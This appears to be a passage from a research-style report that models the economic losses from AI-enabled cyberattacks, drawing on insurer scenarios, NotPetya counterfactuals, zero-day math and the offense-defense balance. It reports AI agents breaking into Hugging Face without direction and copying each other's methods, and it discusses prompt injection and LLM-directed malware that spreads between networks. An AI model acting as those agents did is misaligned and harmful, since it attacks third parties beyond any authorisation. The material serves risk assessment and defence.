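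### From one failed sector to a whole economy

In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling explains the dynamic inoperability input-output model, which actuaries use for such estimates. Inoperability is the share of its normal function that a sector has lost. It is the sum of the direct damage to the sector and the function it loses because other sectors are disrupted.

In a hypothetical economy with two sectors, an attack directly disables 19% of payments. Shops lose half a percentage point of their function for every point that payments lose. Payments lose a tenth of a point for every point that shops lose, because there are fewer sales to process:

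payments loss = 19% + 0.1 × retail loss

retail loss = 0.5 × payments loss

The two equations hold together only if payments lose 20% and shops lose 10%. If payments normally produce $1 billion a day and shops $10 billion, the economy loses $1.2 billion on the first day, although the direct damage was only $190 million. For any number of sectors, *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025), a study of power cuts, writes the same calculation as:

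*q* = (*I* − *A*\*)⁻¹ *c*\*

Here *c*\* lists the initial shocks, *A*\* contains the strength of each dependence, *I* is the identity matrix, and *q* gives the resulting loss in every sector.

The total loss then depends on how long recovery takes. If both sectors recover at a steady pace over 10 days, the average daily loss is half of $1.2 billion, and the total is $6 billion. If recovery takes 100 days, the same attack costs $60 billion. Eling's estimate for an attack on American hospitals also varies by a factor of ten, from $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion, mainly because nobody knows how fast hospitals would recover.

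The method can overestimate or underestimate losses. Jonkeren and Giannopoulos (2014) warn that models that leave out resilience overestimate them. In an outage, for example, shops can take cash and hospitals can write on paper. But the equations assume that doubling the shock doubles the loss, which may understate the losses from a payments outage. If customers lose faith in their banks and rush to withdraw money, a slightly longer outage could do far more damage.

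### How far apart the estimates are

| Scenario | Region | Modelled loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's payments attack (2023) | World | $2.2–16 trillion over five years |
| Lloyd's cloud attack (2017) | World | $15–121 billion |
| Eling's attack on hospitals | United States | $6.2–62.1 billion |
| Eling's attack on several sectors at once | United States | $24.2–47.1 billion |
| Eling's extortion through industrial control systems | United States | $11.6–34.8 billion |
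| Eling's cloud failure | United States | $0.54–1.26 billion |

IBTimes UK's *The $120bn threat* reports an average loss of $53 billion for the 2017 cloud scenario, of which as much as $45 billion would be uninsured. Eling's figure for a cloud failure is at most one-fortieth of that average, but he counts only American losses and assumes that recovery can be fairly quick. An outage in October 2025 gives his figure some support. A system error at Amazon Web Services affected more than 1,000 companies, according to Allianz Commercial (2026), and CyberCube, which models cyber catastrophes for insurers, put the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million. The total economic loss was presumably larger, though, and an attacker who destroyed customers' data would cause a much longer interruption than an error that engineers can reverse.

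*The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risk Scenarios* (Eling, Elvedi and Falco, 2022), the original paper behind Eling's article, gives a lower range of $0.7 billion to $35 billion. The Cambridge researchers previously estimated much higher losses, of $4.5 trillion to $15 trillion over five years, for a scenario in which hidden corruption slowly spreads through a major technology company's products (Westby, 2020, *You Thought COVID-19 Was Bad*). Most published scenarios are milder. *The Impact of Extreme Cyber Events on Capital Markets* (Eling and Schnell) puts the typical upper end at about 2% of GDP, compared with falls of 15% or more in studies of world wars and financial crises.

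### What could have made NotPetya worse

Another way to estimate an extreme loss is to start from a real event and change a few facts. Laux and Bole did this for CyberCube in *Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks*. Over six years, the company had documented more than 100 events that could have become catastrophes. Only seven cost insurers a noticeable share of their premiums, and only NotPetya cost them 10% or more. Laux and Bole think NotPetya would have cost much more if the attackers had used a zero-day with no patch, had intended to harm Western companies, or had hit a more heavily insured part of the American economy.

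AI most directly changes the first of these. NotPetya used leaked exploits for flaws Microsoft had already fixed, and the best models can now find new flaws and write exploits for them. A zero-day exploit would have let the malware into machines whose owners had patched promptly. It would have helped less inside the networks the malware reached, because NotPetya could already spread to patched machines there with stolen passwords.

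AI could increase the number of groups able to attack Western companies, and with it the chance that at least one is willing, even though it doesn't give anyone a reason to attack. If three groups have the ability and each has an independent 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance that at least one attacks is about 3%. With 30 such groups, it is 26%.

The amount of insurance mostly affects who pays. The $10 billion that Laux and Bole call an insurance impact is the usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage, and Verisk put the insured part at just over $3 billion. The total loss depends more on whose software the attackers get into. M.E.Doc's customers were mostly Ukrainian, and the same malware would have reached much further through a supplier with customers in every large economy. Such a supplier probably has better security, but a more capable model could help attackers get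 past it.

### Many zero-days at once

A zero-day in one product can harm only the organisations that use that product. Suppose five products are each used by 20% of organisations, and using one doesn't affect the likelihood of using another. A zero-day in one product can reach 20% of organisations, while zero-days in all five can reach 67%. An attack on several independent payment systems would need zero-days in several products.

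Finding several serious flaws within a few months no longer looks difficult. Calif helped find PHP2Shell and found Java4Shell about three months later. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, though many attackers exploited them across many campaigns. No attacker is known to have used a large collection of such flaws against unrelated products in one coordinated attack.

The exploits also have to work. Attackers had to adapt PHP2Shell to each server, and an exploit that fails on most machines does little to widen an attack. A collection of zero-days also loses value while the attacker builds it, because other people find the same flaws. RAND's old estimate was that others find 5.7% of zero-days each year. At that rate, an attacker holding ten would have a 56% chance of keeping them all secret for a year, if the discoveries are independent. If AI raised the rate to 50% a year,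 the chance would fall to 0.1% for a year and about 18% for 90 days. So although models make a large collection easier to build, they also make it harder to keep secret. An attacker who uses all ten at once also gives up flaws that might have provided years of undetected access.

### Malware that adapts to each network

NotPetya carried a fixed set of methods and stopped where none of them worked. Malware directed by a language model could instead look for whatever weakness each network has, such as an unchanged password or a forgotten server. A small improvement in its success rate could then greatly increase the number of infections. If each infected company gives the malware a route to ten others and it gets into 9% of them, an attack that starts with 100 companies spreads to 90 more, then 81, and ends at about 1,000 in total. At 12%, every 100 infections lead to 120 more, and the attack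 keeps growing until it runs short of new targets or defenders stop it.

Models have shown some of the necessary skills separately. Mythos Preview can complete attacks on an undefended simulated network, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face copied one another's methods. But those agents didn't spread themselves from company to company. They depended on a model running on OpenAI's computers, and the attack mostly died down once many of their runs had stopped.

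The strongest models are too large to run on an ordinary office computer, so AI-driven malware would have to contact a model elsewhere. Defenders could block that connection, and an AI company could close the attacker's account. Attackers can avoid account closures by running an open-weight model on hijacked servers, and cost would hardly stop them. At the prices of AISI's full-length test runs, attacking 10,000 networks once each would cost about $850,000 with Claude Opus 4.6 or $12,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model would fail much more often. Segmented networks and narrow permissions would still help by reducing how many further infections each successful attack causes.

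### Thousands of separate break-ins

Attackers could also cause very large losses without exploiting a shared flaw, by carrying out a much larger number of ordinary attacks. Munich Re found that publicly reported ransomware attacks rose by nearly 50% in 2025 (The Star, *Munich Re*, 2026). The increase may have several causes, but the hacktivist who used Claude to attack 42 organisations shows how many targets one person can now handle.

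*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through a public service, attackers would cause an additional $67.9 billion of harm a year. This would add to the estimated $500 billion a year that cybercrime costs the world without AI (90% confidence interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). About 73% of the additional harm, or $49.65 billion, would come from phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware. The remaining $18.25 billion would come from more skilled groups and states.

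These figures depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. The total is proportional to the $500 billion, so the confidence interval alone puts it anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The researchers also assume that AI doesn't help defenders. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from the common attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Access to the model matters even more. To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what public access allows, and the researchers don't claim that any existing system achieves this.

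An extra $67.9 billion a year would be a serious loss, but it would be spread across separate attacks, which tend to average out over a year. Someone would have to coordinate the attacks to cause a single catastrophe, for example by quietly gaining access to hundreds of companies and disrupting them all on the same day. American agencies already suspect Volt Typhoon of preparing something similar. AI could let the same number of staff hold access to many more networks, though each additional intrusion would give defenders another chance to discover the plan.

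### Too few people to rebuild

Anterola and colleagues keep the harm from each successful attack fixed. That assumption fails if thousands of victims need help at the same time. Suppose 100 response teams can each restore one company a week, and every company loses business until it is restored. With 100 victims, the companies lose a combined 100 weeks of business. With 1,000 victims, the last 100 are restored only after ten weeks, and the combined loss is 5,500 weeks, or 55 times as much.

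This effect occurs when there are more victims than responders can handle, even without a better exploit, so it would make any of the other three routes worse. The CrowdStrike outage gives some evidence for it, because recovery took millions of hours of manual work even though staff already knew the cause and the remedy.

AI can help here too, as it did when Hugging Face's staff investigated the attack on their systems. In the example, halving the time each team needs would cut the loss from 5,500 weeks to 2,750, which is still more than 27 times the loss with 100 victims. But AI does little to speed up the delivery of a new turbine or the replacement of thousands of ruined computers. Real companies wouldn't all wait for an outside team, since those with tested backups can restore much of their own data, and governments could send responders to the most important victims first.

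### What experts and insurers expect

Experts agree less about how AI would affect the size of losses than about how it would affect the chance that an attack succeeds. Murray and colleagues asked nine security specialists how AI would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Their estimates varied much more for the number of attackers and the damage than for the chance of completing each step. When the researchers combined the estimates, the average total was higher than three quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a minority of very high outcomes accounted for much of the expected harm. Language models playing experts gave far lower totals, some less than a tenth as large. Neither group was forecasting a worldwide catastrophe, but their disagreement suggests that a single average is a poor summary of the possible losses.

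CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) describes a "High" setting in the company's catastrophe model for periods when attacks are easier to launch or attackers are less cautious. The company also estimates a 25% chance that loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) will exceed insurers' plans by 10 percentage points in a year, a 10% chance of 20 points, and a low single-digit chance of 30 points. These are estimates of how much a year can vary in general, not forecasts of AI's effect.

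American insurers already had a 30-point rise in 2019, as ransomware that criminals can rent spread rapidly. No single catastrophe caused it, and CyberCube says the industry fully recognised it only when annual results came out early the next year. A similar rise driven by AI could cost insurers a great deal before they adjusted their prices, even if the largest individual attack were no bigger than before.

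Many businesses could also come to depend on the same AI companies. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, proposes six families of AI event for insurers to model, and CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* calls on catastrophe modellers to begin including AI. According to an assessment quoted by Artemis, an insurance news service, the size of this risk depends on how far companies let AI run essential operations. If a model provider fails, customers who use it only to draft emails can write the emails themselves, but many of those who use it to approve payments could stop paying their suppliers on the same day.

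## What the cases share and where they differ

Attackers needed little or no AI in five of the ten cases below, and only two cases required the victim to be using AI. The fourth column shows the factor that changed most, or would have changed most in cases where little or no damage followed.

| Case | AI capability the attacker needed | Did victims have to use AI? | Factor that moved most | What limited the damage |
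|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | None | No | Reach | The supplier's customers were mostly in Ukraine |
| Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Writing exploits alone | No | Success rate, in tests | Restricted access |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Running ordinary hacking tools | No | Attempts | False findings that people had to check, then account bans |
| PHP2Shell | Turning a known weakness into an attack | No | Attempts | Exploits that needed tuning for each server, filters, shutdowns |
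| Java4Shell | Finding the flaw cheaply | No | None seen so far | Exploits that work on only one product |
| Polish energy sites | Almost none | No | Loss per victim | Generation did not depend on the damaged units |
| EchoLeak | None | Yes | Loss per victim | Researchers found it first |
| Salesloft Drift | None | Yes | Reach | Narrow permissions, then cancelled tokens |
| Hugging Face | Breaking in without direction | No | Attempts | Agents wanted test records, and their runs ended |
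| Lloyd's payments scenario | None assumed | No | Reach | Payments run through separate systems |

In the three cases where reach mattered most, attackers went through a supplier and AI skill played no part. Where AI skill mattered, it mainly increased the number of attempts or the success rate. No case combined a highly capable attacking model with a victim's own AI agent as the way in, so there is no evidence yet of how bad that combination would be.

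Counting rows in the table can't show whether model capabilities or exposed systems matter more, because these are prominent cases rather than a random sample, and some victims of the recent AI-assisted attacks may not have discovered them yet. The table is still a reasonable test of the main theories about AI and cyber risk, because each implies that certain things should have limited the damage.

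### Slow adoption and shared tools

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society can manage AI much as it managed electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because firms first have to build products and reorganise their work. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

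In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, written after Mythos Preview appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI-assisted attacks won't necessarily grow slowly too, because attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their optimism about misuse rests instead on defenders being able to use the same tools and having better access to their own systems.

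Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. For years, fuzzers and similar tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them, and software became safer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that at one point 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

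They also doubt that developers can build models that nobody can misuse. A request for a persuasive email gives a model no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so the main defences have to be elsewhere, such as in email filters and browsers. They warned in 2025 that if developers make models refuse all security work, defenders lose a useful tool while determined attackers train their own models.

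The Hugging Face case fits this warning closely, since commercial models refused to help the company's staff investigate the attack. PHP2Shell fits too, because network filters protected many sites whose owners hadn't installed the patch. Slow adoption does limit one part of the risk, because EchoLeak and Salesloft Drift could harm only companies that had connected those products.

But slow organisational change is also a problem for defenders. Organisations often put off replacing an unsupported version of PHP or a default password on a wind farm's controller. Attackers don't have to wait for such changes, so if slow organisational change delays AI's economic effects, it should also leave many systems vulnerable. The fuzzer is also an imperfect precedent, because it typically produces an input that crashes a program and a person has to do the rest, whereas recent models can go on to write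 the exploit and explore the victim's network.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and consider Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing for them. Their view therefore works better as a claim about what defenders could achieve than as a forecast that weakly defended organisations will be fine.

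### One capable model and many old targets

The threshold view holds that one sufficiently capable and available model is enough for a catastrophe, because the targets already exist. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, breaks this kind of argument into five steps:

1. AI is improving quickly, including at coding and scientific research.
2. At some point it could make attacks on critical infrastructure much easier.
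3. Enough people want to do such harm that some of them will try.
4. Society can't reliably stop them at present, and one success could be catastrophic.
5. The only solution is therefore to keep these models from spreading.

She accepts the first four steps and rejects the last. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the writer Derek Thompson praises the normal-technology essay but asks what happens if it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor report that he is more worried than they are because AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't foresee.

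Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that attackers can also concentrate on the weakest point, while "defense must hold everywhere". For example, if a company has 200 machines facing the internet and each has a 99% chance of being fully patched, there is an 87% chance that at least one is not, assuming the machines are independent. An attacker who can check all 200 with little effort will usually find a way in.

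The table supports the claim that the targets already exist, since eight of the ten cases didn't require victims to use AI. It gives less support to the claim that a capable model is enough. With PHP2Shell, attackers had a serious flaw to exploit, public details about it, access to AI tools and tens of millions of vulnerable services, yet researchers confirmed few break-ins in the first three weeks.

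A supporter could reply that the real threshold is a model that reliably adapts such an exploit to each server. That may be right, and frontier models can already do some of this work. But the view can't be tested if its supporters raise the threshold whenever a wave of attacks is smaller than they expected. A testable version is that once anyone can download a model that adapts exploits unaided, the share of vulnerable servers that attackers break into will rise sharply within weeks. If that didn't happen, it would be strong evidence against the view.

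Security specialists also disagree about what an impressive model means for an ordinary company. CPPPE's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, from a policy centre at the University of Maryland, calls Mythos Preview "a visible capability threshold crossing". TrustedSec's *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* agrees that the model is very good at finding bugs but denies that most defenders should drop everything to prepare for autonomous attacks. TrustedSec argues against alarm even though alarm could bring a security firm business. The Polish case supports this view, because the attackers there mostly needed passwords that nobody had changed.

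### Using the delay to prepare

Toner agrees that dangerous models will arrive but thinks the delay before they become widely available is valuable. She calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent.

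She argues against trying to stop the spread altogether because reproducing a fixed level of ability gets rapidly cheaper, even though training the best model gets more expensive each year. Restrictions on the largest computing centres can therefore slow the development of the most advanced models, but they can't permanently keep a particular hacking skill from criminals, who may eventually be able to run a model that has it on a laptop. A government that tried to do so would have to monitor a growing number of people, with declining success.

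Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, or researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Toner suggests using the time to, for example, help infrastructure operators rework their security, get new AI abilities into widely used defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. She stresses that she isn't a cybersecurity expert.

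Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt to use such a buffer, and CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* describes its purpose in much the same terms. But a buffer of several months can run out before anyone installs a fix. Suppose it lasts 210 days, and owners patch half of their remaining systems every 43 days once a fix is out. If checking the flaw and writing the patch take 150 days, owners have 60 days left, and 38% of systems are still vulnerable when the buffer ends. If those steps take 30 days, about 5% are. With a 120-day buffer, the 150-day process wouldn't produce a patch in time.

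More time alone wouldn't fix some of the problems in these cases. Owners had years to change the passwords that let attackers into the Polish controllers, and many old PHP installations will never get an official patch. Microsoft, by contrast, protected every Copilot customer from EchoLeak with one fix on its own servers. A short buffer is therefore most useful where a few companies can act on behalf of many users.

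Having a better model than attackers also gives defenders less of an advantage as a field approaches a performance ceiling, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). If a cheap model can already exploit an old flaw every time, a better model can't do much more with that flaw, and safety depends on whether the system's owner has fixed it.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make already widespread models better at hacking. She also excludes the danger of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. That exclusion matters in the Hugging Face case because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so outsiders were exposed before any buffer for that model could help them.

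### Why more searching may help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding software flaws, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. Better AI tools have the same effect as more investment, because each side finds more flaws for the same effort.

Their model counts the zero-days an attacker can expect to have, meaning the flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If a system has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, then as long as neither side has found them all:

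expected zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The attacker's number of zero-days is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the fraction of flaws the defender has missed. If each side finds 10 of 100 flaws, the attacker has 10 × 0.9 = 9 zero-days, because the two sides have mostly found different flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, because the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds, and if each finds all 100, it is zero.

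For simplicity, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody introduces new flaws during the period, and that the number of flaws found rises in proportion to effort. The model also implies that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, as if every system got the fix immediately.

That last condition matters a great deal. A simple extension gives each system only some chance of having the fix for a flaw the defender found. The table shows how many out of 100 flaws found by the attacker would still work on a typical system.

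| Flaws each side finds | Every fix installed | 80% installed | 50% installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

When owners install 80% of the fixes, defenders still benefit eventually, but the turning point comes later and attackers can still use a fifth of the flaws. When owners install half or fewer, more searching always helps the attacker. These estimates are too favourable to the defender, because attackers can also study a patch to learn about flaws they hadn't found. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, which suggests that many install too few fixes to benefit from more searching, although the list isn't a random selection of flaws.

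*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses separate variables for whether a patch exists and how many systems have adopted it. How quickly the supply of flaws runs down also matters. CSET expects defenders to benefit from tools that only speed up discovery, but creative methods that keep turning up new flaws may do more harm than good, because they give attackers more flaws to use and defenders more to fix.

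The other assumptions can be wrong in ways that favour either attackers or defenders. Overlap between the flaws the two sides find, like the overlap among the three PHP teams' findings, favours defenders. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automation "ambiguous". But developers who use AI to write more code may add flaws faster than anyone removes them.

Attackers and defenders may also invest unequally in finding flaws. If attackers find 50 of 100 flaws in a hospital's software but its maintainers find only 10, the attackers have 45 zero-days, compared with 25 if the maintainers had also found 50. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this argument to trailing-edge organisations, which lag in security. It also reports a prediction that AI will give defenders "a larger number of more complex products to defend", while helping them design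 less vulnerable ones.

The model of a contest to find flaws fits only some of the cases, such as Mythos Preview, PHP2Shell and Java4Shell. Attackers used stolen tokens in the Drift breach and default passwords in Poland, so they didn't need to discover anything.

Prompt injection resembles another of Garfinkel and Dafoe's examples, a ship defending itself against missiles. They don't expect the ship's defence to catch up with the attack, because it can't cover every path a missile might take. If the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, 9% of the missiles get through. With ten times as many missiles and interceptors, 9% still get through, so ten times as many hit the ship. Similarly, an attacker can reword a planted instruction in endless ways, and detecting one version doesn't remove the others. So in the long run, limiting what an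 agent may do should work better than trying to detect every malicious instruction.

Researchers disagree about whether a single pattern holds. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 effects and concludes that the field is too varied for one answer. The cases fit the second conclusion better, as the contrast between Copilot and old PHP servers shows.

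### Where multiplying four factors goes wrong

Attempts, success rate, reach and loss per victim are useful for comparing cases, but multiplying them into a single figure can hide what AI changes. An AI product that companies adopt for defence can lower the success rate of ordinary attacks while raising the reach of a rare one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for finding flaws defensively may also help attackers.

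In the hypothetical example that introduced the four factors, 1,000 attempts a year led to an expected loss of $50 million. If 2,000 companies install the same AI security product and the success rate halves, the expected loss from ordinary attacks falls to $25 million. But attackers also make ten attempts a year on the product's supplier, each with a 0.1% chance of reaching all 2,000 customers. These attempts add $20 million to the expected loss.

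The total falls from $50 million to $45 million, so adoption looks beneficial. Yet there is now a 1-in-100 chance each year of a $2 billion loss that wasn't possible before. One average success rate and one average reach would conceal this. It is better to calculate each route separately and add them up:

expected loss = sum over routes of (attempts × success rate × reach × loss per victim)

Even this version of the formula misses losses that don't come from attacks. The CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers, but the formula gives a loss of zero because there were no attempted attacks. CSET thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if the tools work reliably and defenders can keep up with new discoveries, but calls that advantage "far from guaranteed".

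The factors can also rise together. In a hypothetical example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year. In nine years out of ten, 0.1% succeed and each success reaches one organisation. In the tenth year, attackers have a working exploit for a shared product, so 10% succeed and each success reaches 100 organisations. The average is about 1,000 organisations a year, but multiplying the number of attempts by the average success rate and the average reach gives only about 119. Attackers have good reason to aim their best exploits at shared suppliers, so real estimates made this way could also be too low.

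Agents that attack on their own cause a different problem, because capability affects adoption. A company that gets a better model will probably give it more work. If the new model succeeds at break-ins twice as often, companies run three times as many tasks, and the same share of tasks turns into attacks, successful attacks rise sixfold.

The table's column on AI use by victims also doesn't capture this risk. The attack depended on OpenAI deploying agents, whether or not Hugging Face used any. That deployment led to the attempts, and the agents were skilled enough to break in. The loss can't sensibly be divided between capability and adoption, because the attack required both.
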